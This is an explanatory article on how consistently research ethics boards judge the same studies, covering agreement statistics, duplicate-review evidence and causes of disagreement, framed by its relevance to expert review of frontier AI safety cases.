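# How consistent are expert review boards, and can AI safety cases be judged reliably?

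## What do review boards decide, and how is their consistency measured?

An ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and a research ethics committee (REC) in Britain. Its members read the study's written plan, called the protocol, and the forms that participants will sign, then decide whether the study may go ahead. Many boards do the same job under the same rules, so researchers can submit one study to several boards and compare their decisions.

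That comparison now matters outside medicine because governments and AI companies are interested in having experts review arguments that an AI system is safe enough to release. Anyone relying on such a review would want to know whether a second panel would reach the same judgment, and whether either panel would be right.

### Who sits on an ethics board, and what the members weigh

American boards work under the Common Rule, a regulation for research that federal agencies conduct or support. The agencies first published it in 1991 and left it almost unchanged until a major revision in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The revised rule, reproduced in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires a board to have at least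 five members, including at least one from a scientific field, one from a nonscientific field, and one from outside the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study do not take part in its review, and outside experts may advise but not vote. At a full meeting, the board approves a study if a majority of the members present vote for it.

Before they approve a study, the members have to find that all of the following hold:

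- The design keeps risks to participants as low as sound research allows.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.
- The selection of participants is equitable.
- The researchers will obtain informed consent and document it, unless the board has grounds to waive this.
- Where appropriate, the researchers will monitor the data for signs of harm and protect participants' privacy.
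- Extra safeguards cover people who are vulnerable to coercion, such as children and prisoners.

"Reasonable" and "equitable" have no numerical definitions. The Common Rule defines "minimal risk" as risk no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations, but board members still have to judge how much risk daily life involves.

The board can approve the study, require modifications, or disapprove it. If it disapproves, it must give the investigator its reasons in writing. For a low-risk study, the chair or one experienced member may approve it alone, but only the full board can disapprove it. Some of these rules may change, since HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule that would widen exemptions for low-risk research.

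The British system is more centralised. The Health Research Authority appoints all 64 committees in England. The committees have over 900 members, including more than 280 lay people with no professional background in research or care, according to the Authority's *People like you review health and social care research studies*. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), a meeting needs at least five members, including the chair and a lay member. The committee gives a favourable opinion, a favourable opinion subject to conditions, or an unfavourable one. The Authority's guidance for applicants also lists a "provisional" opinion, which means the committee withholds its final answer until the researchers have dealt with its concerns.

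### Safety cases and the people who might judge them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out how they could work for the most capable AI models. In the simplest version, the developer argues that a model cannot cause a catastrophe even if someone tries to use it for one. Much of the evidence for that comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon. The developer writes the case, an internal team or an outside auditor reviews it, and the company's leadership or a regulator decides. Sometimes the regulator would both review the case and make the decision.

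Safety case review is fairly similar to ethics review. In both, the applicant carries the burden of proof, and the reviewers apply a standard ("reasonable", "safe enough") that they cannot simply look up. Their scope is very different, because the Common Rule tells boards to set aside the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, whereas a safety case is mostly about the model's later use. Buhl and colleagues list consistency as a weak point of safety cases. An inspector can check compliance with a fixed rule in much the same way every time, but a verdict on a safety case depends heavily on the regulator's judgment.

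### What two panels can disagree about

Suppose two boards review the same trial and both require modifications. One wants a clearer consent form. The other has no objection to the form but thinks the payment to participants is high enough to pressure them into joining. The boards' verdicts match, but their reasons differ, and so do their conditions (the changes the applicant must make). A researcher who recorded only the verdicts would report perfect agreement.

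Two boards may also share a worry about payment but reach different decisions, with one asking for a lower sum and the other refusing the study. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, summarise earlier work as finding that committees are fairly consistent in their final opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons, so how consistent ethics boards appear depends largely on which level is measured.

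Reasons are harder to count than verdicts. Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments in committees' minutes into themes and called a theme a "top theme" if more than half the committees had raised it. Each committee's score was the share of its themes that were top themes, from 0 if none were to 1 if all were. The score is crude in that it does not separate favourable comments from unfavourable ones, so a committee that praised a consent procedure and one that condemned it would both count as having raised the same theme.

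### Agreement and correctness

Reliability is how consistently different reviewers, or the same reviewer on two occasions, judge the same submission, and validity is how correct their judgments are. Duplicate review measures reliability by having two or more panels judge the same submission without seeing each other's work. It can measure validity only if the correct judgment is already known, which it usually isn't for ethics boards.

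Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, writes that there is no benchmark for the quality of a board's decisions, and he finds wrongly consistent decisions as troubling as arbitrarily inconsistent ones. Counting injured participants would not provide a benchmark, because a board's task is to decide whether risks are justified, not to eliminate them, and because it would be very hard to assemble a comparison group from unreviewed research. Rosenfeld still wants boards to track their consistency as a minimum. He adds that variation can be a sign of good judgment when the facts differ and the board explains the difference in its decisions.

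Pooling several boards' judgments cancels much of their error when the errors point in different directions, as when one board happens to be strict about payments this month and another happens to be lenient. If every board underrates the same risk, pooling does not help, and the boards will agree closely even though they are all wrong. The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* states that British committees take the information in an application on trust and do not investigate whether it is true. A false statement could therefore mislead every committee in the same way, and duplicate reviews would not reveal it.

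### Percentage agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the number of submissions on which two panels give the same verdict divided by the number they both judged. Its weakness is that two panels will often agree by luck, especially if both say yes to nearly everything. Kappa is the usual correction:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the two panels' verdicts were independent. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number.

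Take two invented boards that each review the same 100 protocols and each approve 80.

| | Board B approves | Board B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board A approves | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Board A rejects | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two boards agree on 68 + 8 = 76 of the 100 protocols, so Pₒ is 0.76. If each board had independently approved 80% of protocols at random, both would have approved 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both would have rejected 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so Pₑ is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25.

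So 76% agreement is only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement, because the boards often disagreed about which protocols to reject. Of the 20 protocols that Board A rejected, Board B rejected only 8 and approved the other 12.

The table also puts an upper limit on validity. If each protocol has one right verdict, one board is wrong on each of the 24 splits. That makes at least 24 errors in 200 verdicts, so the boards' average accuracy is at most 88%. It could be far lower, because the table doesn't show whether the 76 shared verdicts are correct.

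Kappa depends strongly on the approval rate. If each board approved 50 of the 100 protocols and they still agreed on 76, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.52. If each board instead approved 95 and rejected 5, with no rejections in common, they would agree on 90 protocols, but kappa would be about −0.05.

Statisticians object that kappa can be low despite high agreement when most cases belong to one class. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. Observed agreement was 84% on whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, but kappa was 0.04 because almost every trial had randomised individuals. The confidence interval for kappa ran from −1 to 1, so the estimate carried almost no information. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement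 Model* explains that skilled raters may put most cases in one class because most cases belong there, but kappa does not reflect that skill.

Zec and colleagues recommend AC1, a coefficient devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible verdicts, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall approval rate. For the boards in the table, chance agreement falls to 0.32 and AC1 is 0.65, compared with a kappa of 0.25. But AC1 is 0.89 for the two boards that never rejected the same study, which is misleadingly reassuring if a panel's purpose is to catch the rare bad submission. It seems safer to publish the full table of verdicts, or at least the overlap in rejections, alongside any coefficient.

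Kappa is undefined when two panels approve everything, because the formula divides zero by zero. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters all gave the same answer every time on five items, so the researchers could not estimate kappa for those items.

The verbal labels often attached to kappa values should also be read with caution. On the common scale of Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.25 is "fair" agreement, while Zec and colleagues read anything under 0.4 as a sign of discordance. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch described their own cut-offs as completely arbitrary.

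For scores, as opposed to yes-or-no verdicts, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. In a common version:

ICC = V(submissions) / [V(submissions) + V(reviewers) + V(leftover)]

V stands for variance, the usual measure of spread. The reviewers' term covers differences in how harshly reviewers mark, and the leftover term covers everything else, such as one reviewer's dislike of one proposal. If the three variances are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, the ICC is 1/3. *Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale* uses a common set of bands that rates an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and anything higher as excellent.

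A published ICC may describe one reviewer's scores or the average of several reviewers' scores, so readers have to check which. Averaging the scores of two independent reviewers halves the second and third terms, which raises the ICC in the example from 0.33 to 0.5 even though neither reviewer has become more reliable. Like kappa, the ICC also depends on the mix of cases. If the submissions are all of similar quality, the ICC drops however careful the reviewers are, because there is little real difference to detect.

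### Four ways to collect the evidence

All of these measures need two or more panels to judge the same thing, which normal review procedures increasingly prevent. In Britain, at most one committee reviews a proposal unless the law requires another review or the applicant appeals.

American multi-site studies used to produce duplicate reviews, because each hospital or university could send the shared protocol to its own board. These reviews are especially valuable as evidence because the boards were making real decisions. But the boards may not have judged the same thing, since local populations and state laws differ, and a research team that has just answered one board's objections may send the next board a better application. Duplicate reviews have also become less common. Since January 2020 the Common Rule has required American institutions that collaborate on a study to rely on a single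 IRB, whose decision covers every site, except where the law requires more than one review or a federal agency judges the arrangement unsuitable.

A researcher can remove the local differences by writing a test protocol and sending identical copies to many boards. Planting flaws in the protocol brings this design closer than the others to measuring validity, because the researcher knows some of the flaws the boards should find. However, planted flaws may be easier to spot than the flaws in real proposals. The main drawback is that the review is less realistic, since board members who know that no patient will ever enroll may read more or less carefully than usual.

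In the Health Research Authority's Shared Ethical Debate exercises, staff take a real application that has already had its final opinion and, with the researchers' permission, send it to around twenty committees, which discuss it at their meetings and return their minutes. Trace and Kolstoe analysed two of these exercises and noted that the committees knew they were not doing a real review. Some seemed to overcompensate with long lists of comments, while others had surprisingly little to say. The committees also could not question the researchers, which often settles a concern in a real review, so Trace and Kolstoe doubt that the verdicts accurately measure consistency. They trust the lists of concerns more, because a committee usually has most of its discussion before the researchers join the meeting.

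Blinded submission, or the "mystery shopper" method, avoids both problems. Gale and colleagues submitted a planned trial of feeding practices for premature babies during blood transfusions to twelve English committees, none of which knew about the comparison. The researchers could answer questions and revise the study, as in a normal review. Ten committees wanted written answers before they settled on an opinion, so counting verdicts after the first letter would give quite different results from counting them at the end. Conditions still varied, because a researcher attended six of the meetings, spoke by telephone to four other committees, and had no conversation with the remaining two. That could matter, since an earlier study that Trace and Kolstoe cite found that researchers who attended were more likely to get a provisional opinion instead of an unfavourable one. The method also takes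 a lot of volunteers' time to learn about one trial, and Gale's team had chosen that trial partly to test contentious features of its design.

None of the four designs, as usually run, gives the same board the same protocol twice. A disagreement between two boards might therefore reflect a lasting difference in outlook or just which members attended. An English committee can have up to eighteen members, but only five are needed for a meeting. Rosenfeld proposes that boards routinely compare new decisions with their own past decisions on similar studies. This would help distinguish the two explanations, but only for kinds of research that a board has seen before.

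## How often do ethics boards disagree about the same study?

Ethics boards nearly always eventually approve routine studies, but their verdicts on contentious ones can split almost evenly. For both kinds of study, boards usually differ more in the changes they ask for and the reasons they give than in whether they let the study go ahead.

### When nearly every board says yes

Much of the American evidence comes from trials in which each hospital sent a shared protocol to its own board. Silverman, Hull and Sugarman (2001), in *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions*, compared 16 boards at hospitals that took part in one such trial, which tested whether patients with acute lung injury did better when the ventilator gave them smaller breaths than was traditional. One board waived the requirement for informed consent. Five allowed researchers to obtain consent by telephone,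 and three let them enrol prisoners, for whom the Common Rule requires extra safeguards.

One way to compare these splits is to calculate the chance that two boards picked at random differ. If *a* boards give one answer and *b* give the other, *a* × *b* pairs of boards differ. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* boards, so sixteen boards make 120 pairs. On telephone consent, 5 × 11 = 55 pairs differ, or 46%. On prisoners, 3 × 13 = 39 pairs differ, or about a third, and on waiving consent, 15 pairs differ, or one in eight. The highest possible figure for a yes-or-no question is slightly more than 50%, which an even split gives, so the boards were almost as divided as they could be on telephone consent.

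Stair, Reed and colleagues (2001) tracked how 44 American boards reviewed one protocol from an asthma research network. The boards' first responses varied widely, but every board eventually approved the study. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* (Kästner, Behre and colleagues, 2015) reports that 91% of the boards wanted changes to the consent form and 43% wanted changes to the protocol.

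Kästner and colleagues also reported on two studies that their coordinating centre had sent to boards in Germany and Austria. One screened children for Fabry disease, an inherited metabolic disorder, and went to 19 boards. The other tested a device for removing blood clots from stroke patients and went to 16. No board objected to either study, but about half wanted changes to the consent documents. Most of the 65 requested changes were small. Readability, grammar or word choice accounted for 23 of them, and only two concerned the risks of the intervention.

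*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes boards that agreed much more closely. In the study they reviewed, nurses at 14 American hospitals used pocket cards to record everyday failures in their work. A board in San Antonio approved the study first, and the coordinators then gave every hospital a standard protocol, application and consent form. All 14 sites won approval without revisions, and the boards differed only on details such as whether nurses had to consent in writing.

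No board in these five studies finally refused, but many pairs of boards would have set different conditions:

| Study | Condition | Boards for and against | Chance that two boards differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation trial | Consent by telephone allowed | 5 and 11 | 46% |
| Asthma trial | Changes to the protocol | 19 and 25 | 50% |
| Fabry screening | Changes to consent documents | 7 and 12 | 49% |
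| Stroke device | Changes to consent documents | 8 and 8 | 53% |
| Nurses' pocket cards | Written consent required | 12 and 2 | 26% |

The unanimous approvals are slightly weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. A hospital whose board refused the ventilation trial could not have taken part, so it would not have been in the sample. In the German and Austrian studies, the later boards knew that the coordinating site's board had already said yes, and two boards in each study accepted an earlier decision without their own review. The coordinating boards asked for 19 and 15 changes. No later board asked for more than ten, presumably in part because the researchers had already fixed the problems the first board found. The nurses' study carried little risk and came with a ready-made package, and without a comparison group nobody can tell which of these produced the agreement.

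Boards also disagree about how risky a study is, which determines how closely they review it. Kästner and colleagues cite a genetic study of cystic fibrosis that went to 31 American boards. Seven considered the risk minimal and used the expedited procedure, while 24 held a full review. Two boards picked at random would have chosen different procedures 36% of the time.

Green and colleagues (2006) sought approval for an observational study of how well clinics followed guidelines for diabetes and high blood pressure at 43 Veterans Affairs clinics. One site exempted it from review, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Two sites picked at random would have handled it differently 44% of the time. The median approval took 248 days, compared with 38 days for the asthma trial, which tested a treatment.

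### When the study is contentious

Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006) noted that most earlier evidence came from single studies submitted to many committees. In Britain, they therefore compared decisions on 18 applications, each reviewed independently by three committees within one regional health authority. The three committees reviewing an application agreed in 11 cases and disagreed in the other seven.

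The three committees' kappa was 0.286, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.73. The committees therefore probably agreed more often than they would by chance, but the interval runs from slightly worse than chance to fairly good agreement. Angell and colleagues call the result "slight" agreement, although it counts as "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale. They chose the 18 applications deliberately, so the result may not hold for the applications that committees usually review. If every split was two committees against one, 14 of the 54 pairs of verdicts differed, or 26%.

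In each of three later exercises, a larger number of committees reviewed a single study. Two of these exercises were part of the Health Research Authority's Shared Ethical Debate series. In exercise 19, fifteen committees reviewed a placebo-controlled trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one. In exercise 20, twenty committees reviewed a study of a "safer sleep box" for newborn babies who share a bed with their parents. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one, citing safety or the involvement of vulnerable mothers.

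The third example comes from *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) arranged a blinded submission of their WHEAT trial to twelve committees. The trial would test whether to withhold milk from premature babies during blood transfusions. Withholding milk and continuing to feed were both already in wide use. The application was contentious because it proposed opt-out consent, under which eligible babies would join the trial unless a parent objected. Nine committees eventually gave a favourable opinion and three refused.

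The same pair-counting gives the following results:

| Exercise | Verdicts | All pairs | Pairs that differ | Chance that two committees differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 | 9 × 6 = 54 | 51% |
| Sleep box | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 | 15 × 5 = 75 | 39% |
| WHEAT (final opinions) | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 | 9 × 3 = 27 | 41% |

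The herbal medicine trial divided the fifteen committees about as evenly as possible, since with two possible verdicts, at most 53% of the pairs of committees can disagree.

These percentages are not all comparable, because the first two rows compare committees that had refused with committees that had not yet decided, while the WHEAT row compares final decisions. For WHEAT, Gale and colleagues counted eleven of the twelve committees as first asking for written answers and one as refusing outright. (The re-analysis by Trace and Kolstoe instead reports ten asking for answers and one approving straight away.) By Gale and colleagues' count, only 11 of the 66 pairs of committees differed at that stage, or 17%. The figure rose to 41% after the committees read the researchers' answers, because nine of the eleven then approved and two refused.

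So a provisional opinion can hide a disagreement that only appears later. It can also exaggerate disagreement. The committees in the herbal medicine and sleep box exercises could not question the researchers, and some of their refusals might have softened in a real review. There is no good way to convert the percentages from those two exercises into percentages for final decisions.

For an applicant who has just been refused, the chance that another committee would approve the study is more relevant. Three of the twelve committees refused WHEAT. If the team had applied to only one of those three, and then picked another of the twelve at random, the chance of a favourable opinion would have been 9 in 11, or 82%. Gale and colleagues advise researchers whose well-argued defence fails to resubmit to a different committee, with a detailed justification.

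The three exercises don't measure how often committees disagree in their everyday work, where refusals are much rarer. Between 25% and 40% of the committees in the exercises refused, whereas committees in the Health Research Authority's system refused about 5% of applications at their first full review in 2015. Two committees that each refuse 5% of applications can disagree about refusal on at most 10% of them, even if they never refuse the same one. Everyday disagreement about refusals must therefore be far less common than the table suggests. This is only mildly reassuring, because the low refusal rate guarantees it however inconsistent the committees are.

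### What the boards objected to

Committees' concerns about a study overlap much less than their verdicts do. For the herbal medicine trial, Trace and Kolstoe sorted 315 comments from the fifteen committees' minutes into 130 themes. Only eight themes came up at more than half of the committees. One of these, the study's objectives and outcomes, came up at 14. Another 106 themes came up at a third of the committees or fewer. One committee raised nine themes and another raised 37.

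Some of the less common concerns were substantial. The researchers had taken care to find a consistent, regulated supply of the herbs, but five of the fifteen committees still wanted evidence that the national medicines regulator had approved the herbs. Eight asked whether the study would collect human tissue in the legal sense, which depended partly on how a committee read "storage" in the Human Tissue Act. But many of the others were clerical, including 37 themes about the information sheets and 11 about the consent forms.

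The committees' comments overlapped more in the sleep box exercise. The twenty committees made 530 comments on 87 themes, and 14 of those themes came up at half the committees or more. Nineteen committees commented on the use of the box, sixteen on whether participants would understand the limits of confidentiality, and thirteen on the vouchers participants would receive. But some committees saw the involvement of vulnerable young mothers as a problem, while others saw it as a necessary part of the research.

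Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee's consistency by the share of the issues it raised that were "top themes". The average score was 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial, 0.35 for the sleep box and 0.32 for WHEAT, so roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of what a typical committee raised was something most of the others had left out. Across all 47 reviews, scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.6, and only one committee scored above 0.5.

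The score depends on how finely the analysts divide the comments. The herbal medicine themes held about 2.4 comments each and the sleep box themes about 6.1, and narrower themes are less likely to be shared. Trace and Kolstoe attribute the lower score for herbal medicine to how contentious the trial was. They may be right, but finer sorting could explain some of the gap. The score measures conformity, so it also falls when a committee notices a real problem that the others missed. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a review was bad.

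The WHEAT letters are more informative because they contain actual demands. The application included an information sheet deliberately kept to two pages. One committee wanted it rewritten to follow national guidance so that it would cover everything relevant. Another found it rather long and complex for parents in that situation and wanted it shortened. Both eventually accepted the sheet unchanged.

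Committees disagreed about opt-out consent, according to the committee-by-committee table that Gale and colleagues published. One wanted a formal record of each parent's decision not to opt out. A second wanted parents to have an opt-out form to keep. A third worried that asking parents to sign a form to opt out could put pressure on them, and accepted a card explaining the process instead. Four committees had no concerns.

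The amount of work varied too. The researchers' written answers ran from 164 words for one committee to 5,227 for another.

The committees agreed on some points. None objected to taking the trial's data from electronic patient records. Ten of the twelve objected to a sentence in the information sheet that told parents care outside the trial might be riskier than care inside it. The researchers replaced the sentence with a statement that taking part in research "may confer non-specific benefits", and every committee that approved the trial accepted this wording.

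In this case, all three committees that refused gave broadly the same reason, which was opt-out consent. One thought opt-out consent could be justified in some studies but not in this one. Another held that researchers should ask for consent whenever they have the opportunity. The third did not recognise opt-out consent as a concept and called it "recruitment without consent".

Committees that raised the same objection did not always reach the same decision. One committee that eventually approved WHEAT first wrote that the opt-out arrangement did not seem ethical, then changed its mind after seeing further data. Two other committees read the researchers' defence and still refused, even though Gale and colleagues had standardised their answers so that all the committees would decide on the same information. Trace and Kolstoe also found, in all three exercises, that committees could have similar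 discussions, as recorded in the minutes, and still reach different opinions. The minutes did not make clear why.

### Do the boards find the real flaws?

A few studies also bear on whether the boards were right, and not just on whether they agreed.

Goldman and Katz (1982) sent three identical protocols to boards at 32 major American universities with medical colleges, and 22 took part. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, each protocol raised serious ethical issues and had a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. The boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently but did not consistently identify what was missing. The National Academies also report that a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs, but the original paper's abstract conflicts with this, so the number of approvals is weak evidence.

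The chair of one participating board later objected that judging scientific design was not part of a board's job, though Goldman and Katz thought it was. If the chair was right, overlooking the design flaws was not a mistake. Planted flaws therefore can't fully show which boards made mistakes unless people agree on what boards are supposed to look for.

Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, invented a medical device, wrote a protocol for testing it and told boards they were looking for a quick turnaround. Two of the three boards they approached rejected the protocol, and American Medical News (2009) quotes reviewers who called it "awful" and "a piece of junk". The third, a company called Coast Independent Review Board, approved it unanimously. Three boards are far too few to estimate a rate, and the investigators may not have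 chosen them at random. But the case is direct evidence that one board can approve a study most others would reject.

Federal regulations list the basic elements that a consent form must contain. Silverman and colleagues checked the forms that the sixteen boards had approved for the ventilation trial, and only three contained every element. Six lacked one, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four, for a total of 25 omissions. Thirteen boards had therefore missed something they could have caught with a checklist, without any difficult ethical judgment.

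Boards' changes to consent forms do not necessarily improve them either. In a survey of reviews at 61 institutions in 1974 and 1975, summarised by the National Academies, Gray and colleagues found that boards often altered the forms, but the altered forms were on average not significantly more readable or more complete than the originals. That evidence is half a century old, and boards today have templates that may work better.

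A government advisory committee on radiation experiments later reviewed 125 studies that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Two people read each study and rated it from 1 (no ethical concerns) to 5 (serious concerns). They gave 14% of the studies a 4 or a 5. These reviewers could have been wrong, but their ratings suggest that the agencies had approved a fair number of worrying studies.

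Unanimity within one board is weak evidence of what a different board would decide, because the members hear the same discussion before they vote. Chlebowski (1984), also summarized by the National Academies, found that one hospital board was unanimous in 97% of cases over a year. Coast's members were also unanimous.

### How good is the evidence?

Edwards, Stone and Swift (2007) and Abbott and Grady (2011) each systematically reviewed this literature. Many of the reports they cover are researchers' own accounts of seeking approval for a study, and few have a controlled design. None measured how well the boards protected research participants.

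The large share of anecdotes probably makes boards look less consistent than they are, because a team that spent months answering contradictory letters has more reason to write a paper about it than a team that got quick approval everywhere. Patel and colleagues are an exception. *IRB challenges in multisite studies*, a more recent case report from researchers on ageing and intellectual disability in Ireland, is more typical. It collects complaints about delay and cost, including an estimate that multiple reviews set one national study back by six to eight months. This is useful for planning a study but does not show how often two boards would disagree.

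The better-designed studies are small, and the strongest of them may be skewed because its committees volunteered. The Health Research Authority invited 88 committees to join the WHEAT exercise. 27 agreed, and the rest gave no reasons for declining. If committees that worried about their consistency stayed away, the twelve that Gale and colleagues used would look more consistent than the average committee. Four committee coordinators also noticed that the same application had gone to several committees, but the Authority explained the exercise to them in confidence and the committee members remained unaware.

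Most of these studies also follow a single protocol through different boards. This can show that boards disagree about that protocol, but not whether they can tell good studies from bad ones. A kappa or an intraclass correlation is meant to measure that, but it requires the same boards to judge a range of submissions. Angell and colleagues did this with 18 applications, but with so few, their confidence interval was wide.

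Some newer work studies consistency without comparing different boards' reviews of the same study. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* found in a survey that only 21% of researchers and 31% of ethics committee members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site of a trial. The survey did not measure how often committees disagree.

Shum, Hey, Wilkes and colleagues read the written procedures of review boards at 36 American institutions, as Kusterbeck (2025) reports in *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit*. Nearly all covered the basics of study design, but only 53% mentioned reducing bias, 57% the tools for measuring outcomes, and 10% controlling for confounders, which are outside factors that can distort a result. If two of these boards were picked at random, there would be about an even chance that only one had written guidance that mentioned reducing bias, though a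 board can catch problems that its procedures don't mention.

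## Why do ethics boards disagree, and is it a fault?

Boards disagree partly because they know different things about a study, read vague rules differently, and have members with different values, and partly by chance. There is evidence for each cause, but there seems to be no good estimate of how much each contributes. A post from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, describes multi-centre trials as a rich source of evidence on how officials use discretion, but its author knew of no research that had identified the root cause of the variation.

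### Vague rules

American boards follow extra rules for studies that involve children. They can approve a study that offers a child no prospect of direct benefit only if the risk is minimal or "a minor increase over minimal risk". The regulation uses the "daily life" definition of minimal risk but does not define "minor increase" or "direct" benefit.

In *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned the chairs of 188 boards and asked them to rate the same list of procedures as if researchers were performing each one on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. The last column below gives the chance that two randomly chosen chairs, among those who gave a rating, would disagree about whether the risk was low enough to approve the procedure without a direct benefit.

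| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase | Chance that two chairs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 152 | 32 | 2 | 2% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 90 | 66 | 17 | 18% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 83 | 55 | 36 | 33% |
| Allergy skin test | 43 | 81 | 51 | 42% |
| Weekly blood draws for six months | 28 | 96 | 60 | 44% |
| Electromyography (a test of muscle activity) | 17 | 83 | 77 | 49% |
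| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 13 | 56 | 111 | 48% |
| Lumbar puncture with sedation | 6 | 23 | 154 | 27% |

Nearly all the chairs judged a single blood draw safe enough, and most judged a lumbar puncture too risky. They were split about evenly on electromyography and the drug study.

Some of the answers also look wrong. The definition of minimal risk includes the risks of routine tests, yet 70% of the chairs rated allergy skin testing, a routine test, above minimal risk. Shah and colleagues estimate that a child's car trip across town in rush hour carries about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The drug study carried the same risk, and 59% of the chairs considered it too risky to approve without a direct benefit. *Trials and Tribulations of Protecting Children from Environmental Hazards* similarly states that the risks of daily life are typically greater than the risks boards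 will allow in research.

Shah and colleagues didn't say which ratings were mistaken. They thought the chairs lacked data, especially on psychological harm, and that some may have worried about how anxious an allergy test would make a child.

The chairs also differed on what counts as a direct benefit. Sixty percent counted extra psychological counselling that the research did not need, although most commentators would exclude it. Ten percent counted payment, even though the federal guidebook for boards said payment is not a benefit.

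"Daily life" is ambiguous too. It could mean the life of a typical child or of the child in the study. Eleven chairs rated a lumbar puncture without sedation as minimal risk for sick children who had already had many, but only four rated it that way for healthy children. Shah and colleagues report a general consensus for using the typical child as the standard, since otherwise researchers could expose children to more risk because they were already ill.

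Chairs who relied heavily on the federal definition tended to rate procedures as riskier. Their odds of putting a single blood draw in a higher risk category were 2.7 times those of chairs who used the definition little or not at all. Older chairs tended to rate procedures as less risky. The odds of putting a sedated lumbar puncture in a lower category were 4.6 times as high for chairs aged 60 or over as for those under 50, though the confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 16.7. A chair's profession and years of board experience made no significant difference, and neither did having a paediatrician on the board.

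The chairs answered this survey alone, whereas a full board might correct an eccentric chair or defer to one. But the survey rules out some of the usual excuses for disagreement, because every chair heard the same description and had no local conditions to consider.

### Who is in the room

Klitzman (2011), in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 American institutions. They described some boards as "nitpicky" and others as "user-friendly". The differences seemed to come from the institution's history, the personalities of the chair and the most vocal members, and whether those people did research themselves. One interviewee complained that some members of a city-wide board, made up mainly of laypeople, would bring four pages of handwritten notes on a very small study.

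In *Behind Closed Doors*, the sociologist Laura Stark, who watched three boards at work, writes that their decisions depended partly on which member the others thought had the most persuasive claim to knowledge. So a board that defers to a member who treats asthma patients may handle a question about asthma differently from another board, even if the written rules and the protocol are the same.

Expertise also affects what a board notices. In *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* (2022), Andrew Hedrick, a protocol analyst at Ohio State University, gives the example of an online survey of hospital patients that asks for age, gender, ethnicity and number of children. A board might reasonably call the answers anonymous. If the survey also asks for a ZIP code, some patients may become identifiable, but only a fairly savvy reviewer will spot this.

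Boards have little time to make up for a missing expert. English committees typically allow 45 minutes for a study, according to Trace and Kolstoe, so any time the chair spends on one member's concern leaves less for the others. This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it because the minutes they analysed did not record who spoke or how the discussion developed. Hedrick says that even within one institution, one reviewer may accept a consent form that another calls too thin a week later.

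### Precedents and bad memories

Stark also describes "local precedents", a board's own past decisions, which members use as analogies when they judge a new study. This should make a board more consistent with itself, but it can also make different boards disagree, because two boards that faced different cases early on will reason from different examples later.

Most boards track their precedents only loosely. Holly Fernandez Lynch, who co-chairs AEREO, a research consortium on ethics oversight, says in *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* that they often rely on institutional memory. The consortium tried several ways of summarising old decisions for boards to consult, but none produced summaries that were at once valid, comprehensive, searchable and quick to write. It next planned to have boards write the summaries during the review.

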